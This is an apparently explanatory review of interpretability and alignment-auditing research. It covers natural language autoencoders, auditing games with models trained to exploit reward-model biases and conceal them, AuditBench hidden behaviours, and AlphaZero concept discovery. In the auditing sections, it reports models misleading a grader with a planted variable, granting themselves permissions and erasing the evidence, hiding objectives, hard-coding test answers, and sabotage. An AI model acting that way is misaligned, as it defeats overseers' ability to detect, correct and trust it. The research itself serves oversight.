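- They added or subtracted a direction computed from the difference between a prompt stating that the model is being tested and a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

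Given these results, the descriptions probably reflect something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld object that it need not be a belief. An activation that represents artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes in the same way. The steering result is harder to explain this way than the other two, because steering changes the activations but not the evaluation prompt. Still, a direction computed from prompts that mention testing could make that topic more prominent without making the model believe it is being tested.

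In the blackmail scenario, the NLA also detected the model's suspicion of a test less often than the model wrote it down. A sample of fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long can easily miss the relevant passage, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it. A rate of 20 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say, the measure is useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating how strongly a model believes something.

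### Right theme, wrong details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are specific claims with no basis in the input or the activation. For example, the description of the carrot couplet mentioned painting in a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Readers can catch such an error by checking the prompt, but that isn't enough to catch a false claim about the model's reasoning.

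To study the claims that they could check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each claim in the descriptions with the text. Claims about themes were right most often, followed by claims about names, then supposed quotations and similar details. Most false claims were still related to the subject. For example, for a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

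The researchers described each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims which recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore advise looking for recurring themes in the descriptions. This seems sensible, but a verbalizer with a fixed habit would also repeat claims, whether or not they were true, and the researchers could establish the pattern only for claims about the text.

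The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined. But in five tests with known answers, such as whether someone can infer a user's traits from the descriptions, scores rose along with the FVE for all three Claude models, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83 to 86 percent. A later version therefore gives a reader more correct information, but no better reason to trust any particular sentence.

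### Picking out a state or saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the training objective. A text that identifies the right activation passes the reconstruction test, even if it contains nothing true about what the activation does.

Their example is a description with two parts: that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstruction. A false claim whose wording led to the same region would score as well as a true one.

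*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) shows how far identification alone can go. One reconstructor, trained for the small open model Qwen3-8B, received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, which is within the range of the finished Claude NLAs. The results come from different models and aren't directly comparable, but a high FVE clearly doesn't require any insight into what the model is doing.

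Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth matters to the score. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on the right subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that closeness to the subject explains this whole pattern, since true claims about a text tend to be the closest. The experiment also did not cover claims about what the model was doing, because all the deleted claims were about the text.

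The interventions give the stronger reply. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" changed the model's answers in the predicted way, which should not have happened if "rewarded" only helped to locate the activation. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but point out that the evidence came from the steering, not the reconstruction score. They also note that the added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a new line in the prompt. The experiment would then show that information about the reward affects the choice of number, but not whether the activation holds a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

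They are right about the score, but the interventions address only part of their objection. Both experiments edited content, such as which word rhymes or which numbers earn a reward. That is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the formula in the prompt affects the answer, but the descriptions that matter most in an audit often concern purposes. When Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, broke an instruction not to use macros, it also put a variable called "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, which is a claim about purpose, like "deciding to soften bad news".

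Šekrst and Geld propose a way to test such claims. The investigator rewrites only the part about the purpose and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction barely changes, the score doesn't support that part, which remains unverified. If it changes, the investigator can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as it would if the claim were true.

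For the bad-news example, the new version might be "deciding to state bad news bluntly". But a "blunt" direction could make any reply blunter, even where the model had not decided to soften anything. The investigator would need to apply the same direction at tokens whose descriptions don't mention a decision to soften. Only a clearly stronger effect at the original token would support the description.

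Šekrst and Geld also argue that independent checks are missing where auditors most need them, because nobody knows the true beliefs or hidden aims of a model in real use. Their own proposal partly solves this problem, since it doesn't require knowing the correct answer in advance. But it requires finding a behaviour that would differ if the claim were false, which may be hard when an aim is well concealed.

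### Trademark or copyright

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures the difference between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully. The October draft tests one published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using the NLA's own reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. The reconstructor turns each candidate description into a vector, and the description whose vector is closest in direction to the real activation is selected.

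The easy version compared the true description with descriptions of activations from other conversations. The true description won all 320 comparisons, eight for each of 40 conversations. The hard version compared it with a copy that another model had rewritten to make one claim false. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The original won 60.2 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. With only 35 conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 47.1 to 72.8 percent, so the result is compatible with chance.

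The angle between the reconstruction and the real activation was typically about 22 degrees. Making one claim false increased this error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to wording than to factual accuracy. This may help explain why confabulation doesn't decline in training, since correcting a single wrong detail would barely increase the verbalizer's reward.

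When an outside model reworded whole descriptions without changing their meaning, this typically did only 2.1 percent as much damage as substituting a description of another activation, so a private code between the two models is probably not the cause. Random word swaps that didn't make a definite claim false scored between 48 and 51 percent, so there may also be a weak preference for the truth.

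Denamganaï treats every original description as true, even though NLAs confabulate. If the original claim was false, the comparison was between two false claims, and even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. Some of the gap between 60 and 100 percent could come from such pairs. The false claims were all about the conversation, so a person could have checked them by reading it. Claims about what the model intends were not tested, and an NLA might do better or worse on those.

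### More layers and a reward for accuracy

Bazzani and Mossing tried to improve the method. Mossing had also worked on the original NLAs. Their version for Qwen3-8B gives the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted mixture of activations from earlier tokens. A short extra phase at the end of training adds a reward for claims that another model judges correct. This version beat the standard NLA on most of their evaluations.

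The extra reward substantially raised the share of accurate claims about the text. When the researchers instead rewarded accuracy throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. For example, a description of an event at a university no longer named a place or a club and referred only to "language or cultural participation". In the successful version, the judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them, so claims about the model's reasoning may not have improved by the same amount as claims about the text.

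Some evaluations tested for information that the model seems to represent but can't report. The researchers took blog posts, old books and essays by language learners, and removed any that revealed the author's age, the book's period or the writer's first language. They asked Qwen3-8B for these facts in 32 ways. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions of a few activations than when it read the document. This result may not hold for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone.

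Every evaluation improved sharply over the first 100 training steps. From step 100 to step 500, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became less likely to reveal how Qwen had solved a maths problem or when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information takes up space in a short text but contributes little to reconstruction, so training gradually replaces it with information that contributes more.

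The descriptions also gave limited help in explaining why the model gave a wrong answer. In one test, a black square marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong option in the 31st. The NLA's description was meant to show whether Qwen chose the wrong option because of the mark or would have made the same mistake without it. Neither longer training nor the new inputs improved performance. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

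An NLA writes up to 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor can reduce the number of descriptions by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that this works for some kinds of information but not others. Signs that Qwen had invented a fact were present throughout the invented passage, so averaging made them clearer until the averaging window became longer than the passage. A word that a model had learned to conceal showed up mainly at the start of its reply, so averaging obscured it.

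### Describing what fine-tuning changed

An auditor may care more about what further training has added to a model than about everything the model represents. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the retrained model's activation for the same input and gave the difference to a verbalizer.

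Neither model computed the difference between the two activations, so they first checked whether verbalizers can describe the result of such arithmetic. They used word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". Taking the activation for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" should give something close to the activation for "queen". In four open models, 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions contained the expected word, and almost none contained the subtracted word.

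They then used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word, such as "moon" or "ship". For most of these models, at least one description of the difference contained the word. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so an auditor could find the word without the retrained model writing anything. Training the verbalizer further, with a bonus for naming the secret word, improved its results on models it hadn't encountered before. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions containing the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent, while the shares containing other models' secret words stayed mostly below 2 percent. With Gemma-3-12B, the share containing the right word rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent. The bonus again requires someone to supply answers, in this case the secret words of the training models.

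A broader change in behaviour was harder to recognise. Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined three models retrained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports, a kind of training that can make a model misbehave more widely. An automated auditor read each method's output, proposed what the training had been for, and received a grade from 1 to 5:

| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
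| Activation Difference Lens (logit lens, Patchscopes and steering combined) | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Questions to the models, without access to activations | 1.80 |

The NLA's descriptions contained the relevant subject, but usually only in passing. A typical one began with the style of a blog article before mentioning advice on unconventional investing. Because nearly every description included labels for genre and format, the auditor took them for the main finding. Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute the emphasis on genre and format to the NLA's training, and the prompt for the warm-start summaries had listed genre and style among the features to look for.

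## A planted hidden objective: tools compared on a concept the auditor does not know

During a pre-release audit, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions and then removed the evidence. According to Bazzani and Mossing, an NLA's descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. That may be right, but auditors don't already know a real model's aims, so they can't check the descriptions against them. For the same reason, when an audit finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the model has no problem or the tools missed it.

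Auditing games avoid this problem. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden aim, and auditors who don't know the aim try to find it. Adebayo and colleagues planted hospital tags in X-rays for a similar reason, but a heat map only had to mark the tag. In an auditing game, the auditor has to find the concept and put it into words, and this answer can be compared with the correct one. This is the closest available test of whether a method can discover a concept that nobody supplied.

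### A model that exploits its grader

In 2025, Marks and colleagues built the target, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its hidden aim is to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, whether or not people would want it. Reward models score a language model's answers during training so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the target acquired this aim in two stages of training. In the first, it learned from text that included synthetic documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. According to this paper, all reward models share 52 biases. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others are dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the target to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that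 it was doing so.

The remaining five biases help to show whether a model has learned a general aim or just a set of habits, because a model with only the trained habits would be unlikely to act on the others. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B with a simpler training method, and their model also acted more often on the five biases they had held out.

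One of the biases described in the documents is that reward models supposedly give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training, which gives the model a reason to keep quiet about them. The original model still revealed something about reward-model bias in 11.4 percent of samples when it had to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. The same technique almost never worked on the Llama version.

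### What the human teams needed

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams that did not know its hidden objective. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams tested the model's behaviour, used interpretability tools and analysed training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without these samples failed.

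A single failed team is weak evidence about the value of data access, because the teams may also have differed in skill, and the same people cannot play again once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers therefore replaced the human auditors with language-model agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent found the hidden aim in 13 percent of runs under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

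Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both important to the agents' success. But SAEs helped only if they had been trained on the same data as the target, including the synthetic documents, and the agents failed with an SAE trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the SAE had mainly served as a complicated way of searching the training data. A real model's training data may contain no incriminating documents for an auditor to find.

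### The 2026 comparison

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the same target using an NLA and an SAE that they had trained only on generic text. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the paper by Marks and colleagues. Depending on the condition, the agent could talk to the target, inspect SAE features, read NLA descriptions or search the training data. It had to report the root cause of the target's misalignment and as many resulting behaviours as it could find.

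Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To win, a report had to establish that the target knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. The agent could name the Oxford paper, find training documents that describe the biases, or find internal evidence that the target labelled its own behaviour as reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added internal evidence because they thought the 2025 rubric gave it too little credit. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader's verdicts agreed with theirs, then kept it fixed for all runs.

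The change is reasonable, since an agent without training data has few other ways to support its conclusion. But it probably helps NLAs more than SAEs. An NLA can produce the phrase "known reward model biases", which the agent can copy into its report, while an SAE produces a list of features that the agent has to interpret. Grading the same reports under both rubrics would show how much the change favors NLAs.

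| Training data the agent could search | Result without an NLA | Result with an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins in under 3% of runs | Wins in 12–15% of runs |
| First stage only | Search alone does well | No benefit |
| Both stages | Worse than with the first stage only | Higher win rate |

The percentages come from Anthropic, which calls the game a toy model of misalignment. Adding an SAE did not reliably help in any condition.

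In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA over the reply. Some of its descriptions, most often those at the token that opens the assistant's turn, presented the chocolate as an example of a known reward-model bias. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already noticed to the aim behind it. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

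At least 85 percent of audits without training data failed, even with an NLA. If each run independently had a 12 percent chance of success, ten runs would have a 72 percent chance of producing at least one correct report (1 − 0.88<sup>10</sup>). But in a real audit, someone would then have to recognise the correct report among the ten without an answer key.

### Chocolate without the reason for it

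The SAE found features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. This is probably because SAEs tend to miss rare features, and generic text contains many recipes but few discussions of flaws shared by all reward models. The verbalizer doesn't depend on a fixed dictionary, so it can combine ordinary words to describe an idea that has no SAE feature.

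The Llama replication suggests that this failure isn't inevitable. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used an existing SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They added up each feature's activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn and examined the 20 strongest features. One was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on mentions of the Oxford study in the synthetic documents.

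This SAE had a single feature connected to many of the biases. But in the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, and to some machine-learning content. Someone who named it from ordinary examples would probably have called it "technical language". The researchers knew about the planted aim when they interpreted the feature and didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know the aim.

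### A layer chosen with hindsight

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA and SAE on a layer just before the middle of the target model. They chose it because Lindsey and colleagues had already located a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor who didn't know the hidden objective would not have had this information.

The choice of layer made a large difference. NLA explanations for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used in the main Claude experiments, often mentioned specific biases but never reward models. This may be because later layers mostly represent what the model is about to write, which depends more on "add chocolate" than on the reason for adding it. An auditor who used only the usual depth would probably have found the biases but missed the hidden objective behind them.

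Bazzani and Mossing saw a similar effect in six models that conceal a secret word. Their standard NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from the later layer it was trained on. Their multi-layer version removes the need to choose a layer, but it still reconstructs only one, so training may not reward it for describing information found in other layers.

### Why a simple search worked

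When agents had only the first-stage data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. In that setting, NLA descriptions were little more than a distraction. Adding the second-stage data made the agents less successful, because they tended to assume that misalignment comes from later stages of training and spent most of their searches on that data.

The game makes searching the training data unusually easy, because the researchers planted the aim by writing documents that explain it. The data behind an accidental aim may not contain such an explanation. For example, a search for "Russian" might not have revealed what was wrong with the training examples behind the language switching in Opus 4.6. The condition without training data therefore better indicates how well a method can discover an unknown aim, even though its win rates were low.

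### Whose knowledge is it?

The NLA's generic training text contained none of the synthetic documents, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its initial weights had already been trained on them. A phrase about reward-model bias could therefore come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights, if an activation about chocolate was enough to trigger what they had stored about the Oxford paper.

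Denamganaï cites evidence that verbalizers' descriptions often reflect the verbalizers' own knowledge rather than that of the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether a verbalizer needs the activations by giving it only the original input. For some tasks, the activations appeared to add nothing.

For winning the game, it hardly matters whether the idea of reward-model bias comes from the activations or the verbalizer. The verbalizer inherited its knowledge from the target, and the rubric covers only whether the target knows of the biases. An auditor who wants to explain the behaviour needs to know where the idea came from and whether this knowledge made the target add the chocolate. One useful control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that is writing a chocolate recipe. If the descriptions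 still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer.

A verbalizer doesn't always need this head start. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained for four ordinary models, without further training, to twelve versions of those models that had been trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. But a single common word is much easier to name than a plan to exploit reward models.

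### Fourteen other hidden behaviours

A result for one planted aim may not carry over to others. AuditBench, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released three months before the NLA paper, covers 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russian interests and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which makes 56 models. Half the models learned from documents describing the behaviour and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

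An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was correct. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The most successful tool had the investigated model continue raw text outside the chat format, starting from a variety of openings written by another model. This raised success to 58.0 percent without access to activations.

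SAEs helped little on average, as in the NLA comparison, but they did help in individual cases. For one model opposed to AI regulation, adding an SAE raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. Activation oracles raised them to 14, and two of the tools without access to activations raised them to 15. Across all the models trained not to confess by the stricter method, the agent did slightly worse with tools that read or changed activations than with conversation alone.

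A tool can also find good evidence that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In other runs, a technique meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those faults.

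AuditBench did not test NLAs, so it neither confirms nor contradicts their advantage. Its auditors also had to find out what a model does, which is often possible by prompting it in enough different ways, whereas auditors in the game with the Haiku model had to find out why the model behaves as it does. The NLA helped them with that but not with finding more behaviours.

In the Haiku game, the agents also knew from their instructions that the target was misaligned, so their win rates don't measure how often an NLA would lead an auditor to accuse a harmless model. The audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models. A human working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the researchers had not trained these saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

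Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, while a problem that arises on its own might be more spread out. Every planted aim in these tests began as a written sentence, so the auditors were looking for something people already had words for.

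## AlphaZero's chess concepts: when no word exists

A language model learns from human text, so an auditor can hope to state its hidden aim in a sentence. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It still learned many familiar ideas, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) used probes to read human chess concepts from its activations. But AlphaZero plays better than any person, and some of what it learned may have no name.

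It is hard to tell how much of what a chess network represents has no human name. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network other than AlphaZero. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. It could also mean that the deeper layers hold familiar information in a form their method doesn't detect, as happened with black and white in Othello-GPT.

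In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

### Comparing the chosen line with a rejected one

AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores possible continuations. The search produces a preferred line of play and many weaker ones. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept often explains this preference. For example, the preferred line might make the player's pieces more active. If the concept is a direction in the network's activation space, activations from the preferred line should lie further along it than activations from a weaker line.

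For each candidate concept, they therefore look for a vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every t up to T

Here z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and the weaker line, and T is the length of the line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small tends to make most of those numbers zero. The problem is convex, so a solution that can't be improved by any small change is also the best overall.

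Suppose a layer has three numbers:

| | Preferred line | Weaker line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| After two moves | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

If we require a gap of at least 1 each time, so that a vector of zeros doesn't qualify, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). The preferred line then measures 1.5 after one move, against 0.5 for the other line, and 2 against 1 after two moves. The solution uses only the first number because it is the only one that is higher in the preferred line both times.

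A plan may also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for these plans. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also compare each preferred line with several weaker ones that branch off at different moves, so fewer vectors fit by accident.

The method uses no labelled positions or suggested concepts, but it assumes that one concept explains each plan and that this concept is a direction involving few neurons. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the method will miss other kinds of concepts.

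The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, because these probably involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training. To choose layers, they counted the independent directions in which activations varied. At layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that the human games don't, though an independent direction need not be a concept anyone could learn.

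### Teachable and new

Most of the resulting vectors were useless because they represented known ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps.

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers collected prototypes, positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the inequalities for a given vector. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes, using the final version's choices as the answers, and tested it on others. The same student learned much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

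The second filter compares each vector with human play. Schut and colleagues approximated each vector using k directions found in human games, then using k directions found in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the squared error with the human directions minus the squared error with AlphaZero's. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and k = 1. If the direction from human games is (1, 0), the best approximation is (0.6, 0) and the squared error is 0.8² = 0.64. If the direction from AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), the squared error is 0.6² = 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.28. They kept a vector only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the vectors that had passed the first filter. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

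A positive score means that AlphaZero's games represent the vector better than a sample of human games does, but some player may still have had the idea before. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, since a new concept may be closely related to known ones such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage.

### Four grandmasters

The students in the human study were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each was assigned three or four concepts, different from the other players'. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase had about four puzzles per concept. The players were never given a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

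| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper reports +6 percent for the fourth player, which doesn't match the counts. The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 correct to 24 of 51. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

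Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, it can't be below about 0.3, given that the changes are whole numbers with this average and this mix of gains and losses. The gain could still be statistically significant, but it is less certain than reported.

A larger problem is that all four players had the same kind of lesson, and the paper describes no control group that studied other positions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The lesson may also have primed the players to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues argue that players this strong already do.

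The student network's results give some reason to take priming seriously. After training on prototypes of one concept, the network also improved on random positions, so it had learned something more general too. The grandmasters' results lacked the comparison with random lessons that the network's results included. A second group of grandmasters who studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves from unrelated concepts would have shown how much of the gain was specific to the concept. Schut and colleagues reasonably call the study a proof of concept.

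### Examples in place of a description

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then withdrew it to e3. A few moves later, White gave up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice is good for White only because Black's pawn is on h6; otherwise it loses. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near its own king.

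Schut and colleagues describe what the two have in common roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They rightly warn that this may not fully capture the concept. A strong player given only this description would struggle to find AlphaZero's move in a new position, and the description would also fit many ordinary plans. The grandmaster who studied examples of the concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

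So examples can sometimes convey what a description doesn't, and they can be tested the same way, by checking whether the learner reaches the network's answer in new cases. But two out of four is far from full agreement, and methods for relating the concept to known ones helped only a little. Schut and colleagues built a graph of such relations, which linked this concept to gaining space and recapturing material. Both links fit the puzzles, but a player couldn't learn from them when to provoke the pawn.

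Examples also have drawbacks that a sentence doesn't. The learner may pick up a different pattern from the intended one, and can't easily pass the concept on without showing the examples again. In this case the learners also had to be among the best players in the world. Chess suits learning from examples because AlphaZero's move is usually a good one to copy. But someone who studies examples of a language model's flaw wants to predict the model's behaviour without adopting it, and may have no score to learn from.

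The student network and the grandmasters learned from positions and moves, not from the vector itself. Their progress suggests that the selected positions share something learnable, but it doesn't by itself establish that AlphaZero relies on the vector when it chooses a move.

### Training new words into a model

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to avoid the problem of language, but suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue more generally for new terms in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. (Kim also worked on the chess study.) They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept, so using an existing word encourages people to overlook the difference. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment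 neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label, such as "sentiment<sub>M</sub>" with M for machine, as a reminder that its meaning may differ from ours in ways nobody has worked out.

They also argue that useful words have a practical level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything but conveys little. Words also combine, so one new term can be used in many new sentences.

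Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and gives it a new embedding. The training data consists of prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training changes only the new embedding, to make the preferred answers more likely, so the model behaves as it did before whenever the word is absent.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemma. Two of the words carried human concepts into the model:

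- **Length.** Asked for answers of at least several hundred words, ordinary Gemma never complied on the test prompts. It did so much more often when a trained word replaced "ensure" in the request.
- **Variety.** Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, ordinary Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 percent chance of hitting a randomly chosen number. Random guessing reaches 69 percent after ten. A word trained on varied answers raised Gemma's chances sharply.

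The third word, "good<sub>M</sub>", was instead meant to show people Gemma's standard for a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for an "extremely good<sub>M</sub>" tiramisu recipe and refused to help when asked for an "extremely not good<sub>M</sub>" one, although training had never included the negated form. On average, Gemma scored answers to "extremely good<sub>M</sub>" requests 3.8 out of 5 and answers to "extremely not good<sub>M</sub>" requests 3.2.

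The response to "not" is good evidence that the word can combine with ordinary language. But the researchers chose the contrast that defined the word, so they didn't discover through it a concept they hadn't thought to look for. They learned about its meaning by reading the answers and describing them in existing words like "effusive". Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it, and that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness.

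A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), had models describe their own new words by answering questions such as what kinds of responses a word refers to. A second model, Gemini, summarised the replies. For a word trained to produce incorrect answers, the description correctly identified that behaviour. Some questions did not produce useful replies for some words. The follow-up also found that trained words worked better than a few examples in the prompt when a model had to satisfy several requirements at once, such as giving a short answer that contained numbers.

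### Would a longer description do?

Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that a model's new word may be unnecessary if the model can explain it in ordinary English. People often extend their knowledge by combining familiar ideas in a longer description, and an explanation that can't be put into familiar terms may not be an explanation. On this view, researchers need better methods for translating a machine's concepts into existing language.

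Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. But they argue that communication becomes impractical without a short word. Without "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

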